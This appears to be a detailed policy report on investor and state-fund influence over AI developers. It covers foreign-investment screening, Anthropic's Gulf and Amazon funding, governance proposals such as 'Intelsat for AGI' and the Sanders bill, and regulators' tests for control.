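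The Treasury began piloting the fast track, called the Known Investor Program, in May 2025 and published proposed terms in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026), an investor would need at least three filings in the previous three years and plans for another within a year. It would also have to give details of its funds, its frequent partners and its "verifiable distance" from adversary countries, including China. Admission would probably speed up reviews, but CFIUS would still judge each deal separately.

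Fitzgerald (2026) reported in September, in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, that the Treasury expected to introduce the programme in 2027. Until then, the ordinary rules apply to Gulf funds. The proposed terms could be awkward for MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, because its founding partner G42 once had substantial Chinese investments. G42 said in 2024 that it had sold them.

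A developer cannot use a quicker approval from CFIUS to judge whether a fund might interfere with safety. CFIUS looks for threats to US national security, and it might see none in a friendly government that wants a model released sooner.

### Thresholds in the UK and the EU

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government of certain deals in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. The current definition of AI covers only work on identifying or tracking people and objects, on advanced robotics and on cybersecurity, so a developer of general models may have to check whether each use of its models is covered.

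The EU leaves the decision on each investment to its member states, many of which set their own thresholds. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that will require every member state to screen investments in a common set of sensitive areas, including some AI and semiconductor businesses. It will also cover investments by EU companies that foreign investors control, so a state fund cannot avoid screening by buying through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. Member states have 18 months to prepare after the regulation enters into force, so the new duties cannot apply before mid-2027.

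| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory filing | 25% of votes in a sensitive business, if one state holds 49% of the investor. Some technology deals have no minimum. | More than 25% of shares or votes in a sensitive area, and again above 50% and 75% | Set nationally. Germany uses 20% for some AI businesses. France uses 25% of votes, or 10% in a listed company. |
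| Smaller stakes | Reviewable if they bring a board role, technical information or a part in decisions | Reviewable if they give "material influence" over policy | Depends on the country. The EU rules leave out purely financial stakes. |
| Buyers covered | Foreign investors | All buyers, including British ones | Non-EU investors and, under the revised rules, EU companies they control |

Non-voting shares can help with the US test but not necessarily with the British one, which counts shares as well as votes. If the sovereign fund gave up enough votes to fall below 25%, it would still own nearly 27% of the shares. It would therefore have to notify the government if the hypothetical campus were in Britain and in a sensitive sector, and the deal would be void if it closed without approval.

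### Stricter controls from the defence industry

When the US government wants to give classified work to a company with foreign owners, it requires an arrangement that keeps the owners away from classified information and from decisions about it. An owner with a stronger position in the company has to give up more.

| Arrangement | When the government uses it | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
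| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to choose a director. | The board formally bars it from secret information and from influence over secret contracts. |
| Security control agreement | The owner can choose a director but does not control the company. | At least one independent US citizen, approved by the government, joins the board. |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company. | Independent directors must outnumber the owner's own, and the company may need extra permission for the most secret work. |
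| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company, and its secrets need stronger protection. | Approved US citizens vote the owner's shares on almost everything. |
| Voting trust | The same as for a proxy agreement | The owner also transfers legal title to the shares to trustees. |

Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner still receives the profits and normally keeps a say in a few major events, such as a sale of the company, a merger, a pledge of its shares, dissolution or bankruptcy. CFIUS exempts some investments from mandatory filing when the investor holds its stake through a company that operates under either arrangement and has a valid security clearance. A company that has only a board resolution does not qualify for the exemption.

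An AI developer could write similar terms into an ordinary contract. For a state fund that owns 1% of the developer, something like a board resolution should be enough. The board would promise to give the fund no technical information and no part in safety-relevant decisions, and an officer would confirm each year that the company had kept the promise. The much larger stake in the hypothetical campus would justify the extra work of a proxy agreement. Three independent people would vote the fund's shares, and the fund would keep its profits and its say in a sale.

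The defence arrangements protect secrets, not the public's interest in cautious AI development. Proxy holders also have to protect the owner's legitimate financial interests, so they might favour an early release for commercial reasons. A developer that copies these arrangements should also instruct the proxy holders never to use the votes to influence decisions that affect safety.

### Who bought FTX's Anthropic shares

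In early 2024, the administrators of the crypto exchange FTX began selling its stake of about 8% in Anthropic to repay FTX's customers. The shares carried no votes, but Anthropic refused to let Saudi Arabia buy them, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*. The reported reasons were national security, Saudi Arabia's relations with China, and the Saudi human rights record, including the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Anthropic's co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei took little part in the talks but had the right to vet buyers.

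Abu Dhabi was an acceptable buyer when FTX sold most of its Anthropic shares. Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* reports that ATIC Third International Investment Company, which the emirate's government owns, bought about 16.7 million shares for $500m, or $30 each. The trading firm Jane Street was the second-largest buyer, at almost $100m. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* cites court papers that link ATIC to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, and show that Fidelity funds were to buy another $44m. About two dozen buyers took two thirds of FTX's stake. ATIC supplied 57% of the money, and its shares would have amounted to roughly 3% of Anthropic.

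The sale shows that a developer may have good reasons to vet the buyers of non-voting shares. A shareholder without votes still profits from the company and is still listed as an owner. It may later invest more and ask for something in return. But Anthropic's refusal was based on a judgement about one country, and some of the reported objections could also apply to Abu Dhabi, since the UAE is not a democracy either. A written policy would have made it easier to see why one Gulf state was accepted and another refused.

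Anthropic has less power to choose its shareholders now that any government can buy its Class A shares on Nasdaq. At the listing price, a fund could spend about $31bn before it held 5% of that class and US rules required it to report its stake and intentions, though many large funds also list their US holdings every quarter. With the founders' special share in place, 5% of Class A carries only about 2.5% of the general votes, so the votes themselves are a small risk.

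### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025, *Wired* obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and said that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He accepted that the investment would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his remark that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on.

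*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports Amodei's argument that Anthropic could limit the investors' leverage by keeping their stakes "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". Anthropic would also refuse to build data centres in the region and keep enforcing its rules on how customers may use its models, according to The American Bazaar.

He also saw that, under this plan, investors who might pay into later rounds could gain "some soft power", and that the largest investments might be hard to get without conceding more. Suppose a developer needs $10bn next year, and a state fund that already holds shares has hinted at providing $4bn. The fund then asks for early access to a new model. The developer can legally refuse, but its managers know that refusing could leave them $4bn short.

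The memo's first claim is therefore right about formal power, since a small holder with no votes, vetoes or technical information cannot force a decision. But the leverage Amodei feared depends on how badly the developer needs the next payment and how many others could make it. Anthropic is in a better position than it was in 2025, because its share sales in November 2026 brought in $107.3bn, more than the minimum Amodei thought the whole Middle East could offer. However, it has committed to spend much more than that, and a smaller developer could not count on raising that much.

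### What MGX and QIA own now

Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, invested in Anthropic in September 2025, less than two months after the leak, as part of a $13bn round that valued the company at $183bn. The fund liked Anthropic's strength in business software and coding, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025).

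By June 2026, MGX owned shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). QIA had invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi state-backed company Humain had recently invested in xAI. Business Standard still counted MGX among Anthropic's backers in November, just before Anthropic's listing. These reports do not give the size of the stakes. None of the investors is known to have a seat on Anthropic's board.

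MGX's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If the three developers each gave MGX technical briefings, he could compare the plans of direct rivals. MGX also has a share of OpenAI's Stargate venture, so information rights in a developer could help MGX negotiate over data centres.

Singapore's GIC is also both an investor and an infrastructure partner. It owns about 1% of Anthropic after investing more than $4.5bn, and in August 2026 it became Anthropic's partner in building data centres, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*. Restrictions on Gulf investors alone would not cover GIC, so developers should apply the same limits to every state fund, with stricter ones where the government poses a greater security risk.

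### The arguments for and against accepting it

The practical argument for taking state money is that it is plentiful and much of it comes from investors who can wait out a pause. Tax rules also give many sovereign funds a reason to avoid controlling the companies they invest in. If a cautious developer refuses the money, a less cautious rival may take it on worse terms, in which case the refusal protects nobody. Some US officials would also argue that Gulf states that invest in American AI are less likely to build their own on Chinese technology.

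But companies can use the argument about rivals to justify almost any concession. Amodei himself described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by building closer ties with Gulf governments. Each new deal makes the next one easier to defend. Even if investors' votes are limited, the profits also go to governments that may use AI to watch and punish their own citizens.

The most serious objection is that a foreign government can get what it wants from the developer's own government. A report by Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee alleges that UAE officials and companies invested in the Trump family's crypto business, and that the administration then took at least ten actions that benefited the UAE, including giving it access to advanced chips. The report comes from the President's political opponents, concerns a crypto company rather than an AI developer, and does not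 prove that the investments caused the actions. Still, it describes a kind of influence that no shareholder agreement can prevent. A government unhappy that a developer withheld a model could complain to Washington instead of to the board.

On balance, a small passive stake from a state fund seems acceptable if the developer could manage without the fund's next payment. If it couldn't, contract terms will do little to reduce the risk, and the developer should borrow elsewhere, sell more shares to the public or build less.

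### Checklist for admitting a state fund

1. Identify the state behind the fund and count all its stakes together, including those of sister funds, state companies and joint ventures. Two funds with 4% each may answer to the same official.
2. Offer shares without votes, and no board seat, observer or technical information. Limit vetoes to the standard protections on the CFIUS list.
3. Check the filing rules in every country where the developer operates, and do it again before changing any of the fund's rights.
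4. Make the fund disclose its other AI investments and its agreements with governments, chip suppliers and rival developers.
5. Limit how much of any funding round one state can provide. A cap of 10% would be a reasonable starting point. Keep enough cash to survive if the fund stays out of the next round.
6. Before a listing, require the developer's approval for every resale. Publish the grounds for refusal, and let the mission body or independent directors decide.
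7. After a listing, ban private block sales to other governments and to rival developers. Require 30 days' notice of any large sale so that the developer can find another buyer at the same price.
8. Apply the resale limits to the company that holds the shares as well, or the state could sell that company instead. Let the developer buy the stake back at a fair price if the fund breaks the terms.
9. Record every request the fund or its government makes for models, chips or exceptions to the rules on use, and show the record to the mission body.

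The hardest request to handle is for a data centre in the fund's own country. The developer should refuse to make the investment depend on one. It can offer to serve local customers from sites elsewhere, or invite the fund to pay for a site in a country the developer already trusts. If the developer still sees a good commercial case for building locally, people who are not negotiating the investment should negotiate that deal, under a separate contract with no cross-default clause linking it to the investment.

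A local site also needs tighter limits than one at home, because the host government controls the land, the power supply and the police. At the local site, the developer should run only models whose theft it could tolerate and do no frontier training. It should keep the encryption keys outside the host country, and the site should be small enough that losing it would not interrupt the developer's other work. If a developer had four gigawatts of computing and could spare 10% (both figures are invented), the local site could be up to 0.4 gigawatts. With a two-gigawatt site, the host government could take away half the developer's computing, and the developer would have to consider that before refusing any of the government's requests.

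## Giving some investors a limited say on safety

The limits described so far are based on the assumption that investors' influence makes an AI developer less careful. That is fair for a shareholder who owns little besides the developer, but less obvious for the largest pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and index funds. These funds own shares in nearly every large company, so they would bear much of the financial loss if a dangerous model did damage elsewhere in the economy.

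### Why a diversified fund might want more caution

In an invented example, a fund owns $1tn of shares, including $20bn in one AI developer. Delaying a new model would take 5% off the developer's value and cost the fund $1bn. Releasing it immediately might cause an accident that wiped out the developer and took 10% off every other holding, which would cost the fund $118bn. If the delay would prevent the accident, the fund should favour it whenever the chance of an accident is above about 0.85% (1 ÷ 118). An investor with $20bn in the developer and nothing else would also lose $1bn from the delay, but could lose at most $20bn from an accident, so it should favour the delay only if the chance is above 5% (1 ÷ 20). If the chance were 2%, the fund should favour the delay and the other investor should favour immediate release.

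The result depends on what else the fund owns. Chip makers and cloud companies are among the largest companies in US share indexes, and a delay could hurt them too. If the fund had $300bn in such companies and the delay took 2% off their value, the delay would cost the fund $7bn instead of $1bn. The fund should then favour the delay only above 5.9%, so it would be less cautious than the investor who owns only the developer. Neither calculation includes harm to people who own no shares.

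*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to everyday mistakes as well as disasters. The companies in a large fund's portfolio increasingly use AI to approve loans, set prices or diagnose patients. A faulty model may repeat the same error many times before anyone notices, and a fund that owns the whole market cannot protect itself by holding other investments.

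Taking votes away from investors also removes a check on founders, who at Anthropic can already outvote everyone else when they agree.

### What large funds can demand

Rosenbacke and colleagues want funds to put three questions to every AI developer they own:

- Who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who answers for allowing it?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
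- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop work that someone has used or tested. A developer that has never stopped anything can say so. Here is an invented example of a good answer: Ana Silva, the head of safety, has been able to halt training without the chief executive's consent since March, 6 of 40 recorded decisions changed after a challenge, and outside observers watched a test of the halt in June.

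Developers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. Funds would publish which developers had answered and vote accordingly, and they could refuse to invest in those that had not.

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI's Foundation may come closest to an outside body with that power, since its safety committee can block a release, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

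Refusing to invest works only when the developer is selling new shares or borrowing, because a fund that sells listed shares merely passes them to another investor. The paper acknowledges that capital "more often prices the speed" than the risk, and it offers no evidence that large funds would behave differently if given better questions. Three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

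Shareholders have already asked for more information about AI at annual meetings. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and about 37% of the votes supported it. A similar proposal at Netflix that June received about 43%. Both failed, and neither included a request to delay a model. The votes are evidence that many investors want disclosure, but they don't show that those investors would accept lower profits for safety.

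At Anthropic, a proposal popular with outside shareholders would still fail if the founders opposed it. Outside shareholders have about 38% of the general votes, so a proposal that three quarters of them supported would get less than 30%. A founder-controlled developer could report outside shareholders' votes separately, which would show a loss of confidence that can't be seen in the total.

### Why investors are often poor judges of safety

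A fund may exist for decades, but its managers usually have to explain their results every year. A manager who votes for a delay must explain an immediate loss, and nobody can prove that the delay prevented an accident. Most funds also own too little of any one developer to decide a vote, so each has a reason to leave the research to others.

Many large investors have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and compete with it. A pension fund may own shares in a developer, its landlord and its chip supplier, and may also have lent money against the chips. Such a fund could support a delay as a shareholder but lose money on its loan as a result.

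Investors' lack of expertise is the hardest problem to fix. To judge whether a test result is alarming, an investor would need technical information that the developer has good reason to keep secret. Giving that information to a foreign fund could also expose its stake to a national security review. A shareholder vote requires at least ten days' notice in Delaware, and much longer at a large listed company, which is too slow for many urgent decisions.

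Investors are better placed to judge how a developer makes decisions than whether a particular model is safe. A pension fund doesn't need to see a model's test results to check that someone independent can stop its release. A sensible investor vote would therefore cover the rules for making safety decisions, not the decisions themselves.

### How Intelsat shared its votes

Some proposals for governing AI give investors a say in only certain decisions. Their best-known model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. Members paid for the satellites, earned a return and voted on how to run the system.

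According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the US share to 60.1%. New members could together receive at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, but 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%. A starting share of about 61% would match the guarantee.

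The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not make all of them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

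The United States got a quick agreement on good terms in 1964 by promising to negotiate a permanent one later. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped U.S. votes at 40%, however much the country used the system. The American company that had managed the satellites also lost that role. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had grown and the Cold War had ended.

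The United States accepted limits on its votes in Intelsat even though it had most of the money and technology. But it wanted other countries to join because a worldwide system would help it compete with the Soviet Union. An AI developer with plenty of willing investors has less reason to share power.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill has adapted the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can, and more cheaply. His plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which is labelled a work in progress. Governments would own a joint project, hire one or more companies to build the AI, and ban the largest training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them.

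| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founding countries together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

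The plan's main text also requires two thirds of the founding countries to agree to a major decision. The attached draft treaty omits this requirement, which could remove the allies' power. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone. A treaty could prevent this by requiring two thirds of all equity, not just voting equity, or by keeping the founders' separate vote. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree in that vote.

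Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably start or stop one with its simple majority. Its allies would have some indirect influence, because the project would follow a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes. They would also have access to "kill switches" at the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The plan does not specify whether one country could use a switch alone. If it could, New Zealand might be able to stop a run that the United States wanted, regardless of New Zealand's share of the votes.

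### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests keeping AI development in ordinary companies and letting people and governments around the world buy their shares. He also suggests stronger boards and possibly a limit of about 20% on any one country's holdings. A company's home government could block a dangerous product or stop development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to seize the company.

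Bostrom gives three reasons for this plan. Laws protecting property are old and well tested, whereas a new international body might fail under pressure. Wide ownership would give powerful people and rival countries something to lose if a government seized the company, and perhaps less reason to race against it. The plan is also close to what already exists, so it could start quickly.

He argues that it would be fairer than a US government project too. His measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned. Both are extremely unequal, and the comparison is little help in judging who controls the company.

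Votes could be far more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom gives the example of share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the basic model doesn't ensure this.

Critics object that the plan would reward the founders and early investors who helped create the danger, and that profit-seeking companies are poorly suited to make decisions that could affect everyone's survival. Defenders can answer that governments could tax very large gains, and that a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and its home government. The second answer holds only if the government is willing to act. Critics also object that the plan would work less well in some countries, because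 investors in a Chinese developer, for example, could rely less on the courts to protect them.

Anthropic's listing already resembles Bostrom's model in one respect, since investors from many countries can buy its Class A shares.

### Senator Sanders's public fund

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the US public half of every large AI company. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the shares partly as a way for Americans to "slow it down". The bill has one sponsor and went straight to the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

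The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to companies with more than $200m of yearly receipts from AI. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the fund to own 50% of every class. The fund would have half the votes in each class, and a seven-member commission would cast them. The President would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party.

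The commission would elect as many directors as its votes allowed. Those directors could put public safety above profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. A company with one class of shares would probably lose control of its whole board, because the commission would usually win with only half the votes, since some shareholders never vote.

Read literally, the law would give the fund half of Anthropic's Class A and Class N stock, plus a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The fund would then have 50% of the general votes, and the founders' share of those votes would fall from nearly 62% to about 31%. The commission could probably elect the three directors chosen by general vote. But it and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would each hold one of the two Class T shares, so they would have to agree on the other four directors. If they disagreed, the Trust, which is meant to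 protect Anthropic's mission, could be unable to replace a director, even though the law is intended to strengthen public control.

The public fund might not favour caution. The commission must also promote workers' welfare, fair competition and companies' solvency, and a future commission might decide that a faster release served those aims. A summary with the same title as the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says one commissioner would have expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI.

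Opponents also see a conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). President Trump has also proposed government stakes in AI companies, but the White House has not explained how it would use the stakes (Fortune, 2026).

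*An End to AI Competition?*, by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, warns that rivals could stop competing if the same owner is in every boardroom. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors. If that ban worked, it might also prevent the commission from asking every developer to pause at once, the safety measure that a shared owner is best placed to arrange.

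The proposal would also make it harder to raise money. Suppose a developer worth $100bn, half owned by the public fund, sells $10bn of new shares. The buyers would get 9.1% of the company, and the developer would have to give the fund the same number of shares for free to keep its stake at 50%. The existing private shareholders' stake would fall from 50% to 40.9%, compared with 45.5% without the free shares.

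Project companies could also fall under the bill. The hypothetical campus earns $6bn a year in rent, so the project company would probably have to give the fund half its equity. That would cut the outside investors' share from 80% to 40% and the developer's from 20% to 10%. The bill also bans joint ventures between AI companies and other businesses, which could prevent the developer from sharing the campus with a pension fund.

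### Who could stop a run, and who could force one

| | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The United States by majority vote, and possibly any founding country with a kill switch | The company's board or its home government | The board. The commission could probably elect all of it at a company with one share class, but only three of seven directors at Anthropic |
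| Force a training run | Probably the United States, within the agreed safety policy | The board, which holders of most votes can replace | The board, on the same terms |
| Raise money | Governments invest, and the project sells further equity in stages | The company sells shares worldwide and borrows | The company can still sell shares, but must match each one with a free share for the fund |

Under all three plans, whoever controls most of the votes can push for speed as well as caution. Bostrom's plan also lets the home government block development, but gives it no stated power to order it. The kill switches in MacAskill's plan likewise work only in the direction of caution. These one-way powers are more useful to a cautious developer than the exact division of votes.

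### A vote that can only add caution

A private developer could copy this feature without a treaty or a new law. Delaware allows shares with limited voting rights, so the developer could sell a class of shares whose holders vote only on a short list of safety questions. The terms below are a suggestion, and no large developer is known to have tried them.

- **Voters:** Only funds with less than 10% of their assets in AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies would qualify. Lenders, suppliers, rivals and anyone who would profit from a fall in the share price would not.
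- **Protecting the mission body:** Nobody could weaken or abolish it without a majority of these votes. This would be in addition to the founders' and employees' consent.
- **Outside review:** Two thirds of the votes could require an independent check of who can stop a training run and whether anyone has tested that power. The developer would publish the result.
- **Requests for delay:** Two thirds could ask the mission body to consider delaying a release, and it would have to reply in writing within 14 days. The decision would remain with the mission body.
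- **No vote for speed:** The class could not end a pause, order a training run or demand a release.

The 10% limit would exclude many US index funds, the investors people usually have in mind when they argue for diversified owners. It would suit a pension fund with more of its money in bonds, property and companies outside technology. If too few funds qualified, the developer could raise the limit, but it would then give votes to investors with more to lose from a delay.

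A rival might try to misuse the class by buying it through a friendly fund. If the class made up 10% of a hypothetical developer worth $200bn, two thirds of it would cost more than $13bn. With that stake, the rival could force an outside review and send the mission body a letter, but it could not delay anything itself.

Pension funds that dislike giving up all their votes might pay slightly more for these shares than for shares with no votes. The votes should be attached to the shares rather than granted as a contractual veto, because US security rules treat a foreign fund's contractual role in decisions about critical technology more strictly than ordinary voting. A fund that owns shares in several developers could ask each of them for the same review. It should take legal advice before asking them all to slow down together, because competition authorities might treat that as an agreement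 between rivals.

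## Testing for influence that needs no vote

An investor with no votes can still make a developer afraid to pause. It may supply the developer's computing, resell its models or control the next payment, none of which appears in a list of shareholders. Anyone judging a financing deal therefore needs a test that covers more than votes. Regulators have built several such tests for banks and mergers.

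### The Federal Reserve's test for banks

A US company that controls a bank comes under the Federal Reserve's supervision and has to stay out of most other kinds of business. Many investors therefore want a large stake in a bank without controlling it. The law says that an investor has control if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares, chooses most of the directors, or has a "controlling influence" over management or policy. Controlling influence is hard to define, so in 2020 the Fed published a set of presumptions about it. These are the main ones:

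| Investor's share of any class of votes | Directors it may have | Business it may do with the bank | Contracts it may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Under half | No limit | No contract to manage the bank |
| 5% to 9.99% | Under a quarter | Under 10% of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses | None that significantly restrict major decisions |
| 10% to 14.99% | Under a quarter | Under 5%, on market terms | The same |
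| 15% to 24.99% | Under a quarter, and not the chair | Under 2%, on market terms | The same |

An investor that exceeds one of these limits has to persuade the Fed that it does not have control. The Fed also presumes control if an investor owns a third or more of the bank's total equity, however few votes it has. The Fed's examples of restrictive contract terms include limits on dismissing executives, raising money or paying dividends, and a duty to meet financial targets.

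Amazon would pass this test at Anthropic. It has no general votes or directors and owns 14.7% of the shares. Even if it exchanged all its notes for shares, it would own 23.8%, still less than a third.

The result changes if Amazon's shares are treated as voting shares. A 14.7% holder's business with the company must be worth less than 5% of the company's revenue or expenses. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110bn over ten years, or $11bn a year on average. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3bn of revenue and an operating loss of $693m, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so its costs were about $34bn at an annual rate. The average payment to Amazon would be about 32% of that, more than six times the limit. The percentage will fall if Anthropic's costs keep growing, but it is unlikely to come near 5% soon.

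The Fed sets no limit on business ties for an investor with almost no votes. That is reasonable for a bank, which can usually find another supplier. An AI developer may not be able to replace a gigawatt of computing for years, so an auditor should base the Fed's business limits on an investor's economic stake instead of its votes. A strict 5% limit would stop most large cloud and chip companies from investing in their biggest customers, so it works better as a trigger for closer review than as a ban.

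### What the competition authorities found

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, which is a lower threshold than control. A holding of more than 25% of the votes is normally enough, and a much smaller one can be if the companies have other ties. Under the CMA's guidance, a lender may also gain material influence if the borrower depends on it so heavily that the lender could threaten to withdraw the loan unless the borrower followed a particular policy. An investor that pays in stages could similarly threaten to withhold the next payment.

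The CMA examined three partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

| Partnership | Decision | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small for a review. |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence. |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not since gained control of OpenAI's policy, so there was no new merger to review. |

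The CMA's Amazon decision did not settle whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70m. The limit is now £100m, or roughly $130m, which is about 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6bn. Business Standard reports that more than a third of that revenue came from outside the United States, so Anthropic's UK sales may well have passed the limit already. The CMA would still need a new deal, or an increase in Amazon's influence, before it could start a review.

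The Microsoft decision is more useful for judging investors without votes. Microsoft could not vote for OpenAI's directors, but it provided most of the money and, for years, nearly all the computing. The CMA noted that OpenAI depended less on Microsoft by January 2025, when OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. This suggests that a second supplier can reduce an investor's influence even if the investor's shares stay the same.

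The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft began in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, and ended in March 2025. It took 15 months, which is too long for a developer that needs to settle a dispute about next month's release.

In the United States, the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the same three partnerships and published a report in January 2025. It found that the cloud companies had obtained rights of several kinds:

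- shares in the developer and, in some cases, part of its revenue
- rights to be consulted, some rights of control and some exclusive rights
- a promise that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud
- access to the developer's technology, performance data or financial information

The FTC's staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lacked. For many of the rights, the published report does not name the partnership they come from, and some terms have since changed.

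The FTC and the CMA wanted to protect competition, and the Fed wanted to know whom to supervise. None of them was asking whether an investor could hurry the release of a dangerous model, so an investor can pass all their tests and still be able to punish a developer for pausing. The form of the investment also affects whether regulators review it. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* notes that non-voting preferred shares have historically kept such deals outside formal merger review.

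### What Amazon could withhold from Anthropic

Amazon has promised Anthropic money that it has not yet paid. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon will provide up to $15bn in steps of $5bn, linked to "Anthropic meeting specified computing-capacity milestones". But AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report, which says the money becomes available "as we [Amazon] reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". When Amazon announced the deal in April 2026, it referred only to "certain commercial milestones".

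The difference matters if Anthropic pauses training. If the next $5bn depends on Amazon delivering the machines, Anthropic can pause without losing the money, although Amazon controls how quickly it builds. If it depends on Anthropic taking up or using a certain amount of capacity, leaving machines idle could delay the payment. Amazon's report is the better evidence because it is a formal filing by one of the parties. The agreement itself would show which condition applies, so an auditor should ask to see it.

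The sources also differ on how much Amazon has invested. NDTV Profit says that it has invested $13bn and can invest another $20bn, whereas AllMind counts $18bn invested and $15bn left. Each pair adds up to $33bn. The $13bn probably leaves out the $5bn of shares that Amazon bought in the May funding round. If so, the $15bn is what remains of the $20bn, and adding the two would count $15bn twice.

A simple way to measure this kind of pressure is to work out how many months of the developer's bills the investor could leave unpaid by withholding its money. Anthropic's commitments for the year from October 2026 come to $69.8bn, or about $5.8bn a month. Amazon's $15bn would cover about two and a half months, and each $5bn step would cover about 26 days.

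Anthropic can manage without that money for now. Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's own proceeds from the public share sale at $79.4bn, with the rest going to existing holders who sold shares. Together with the $26bn from its technology partners and the $131.8bn it held in September, Anthropic has about $237bn. That would cover 41 months of payments at the current rate, not counting wages and other costs. If payments rose to the $103bn a year that its five largest computing deals would eventually average, the money would last about 28 months. Google had more money outstanding than Amazon in the spring, when Fortune (2026) reported that $30bn of Google's planned investment depended on milestones.

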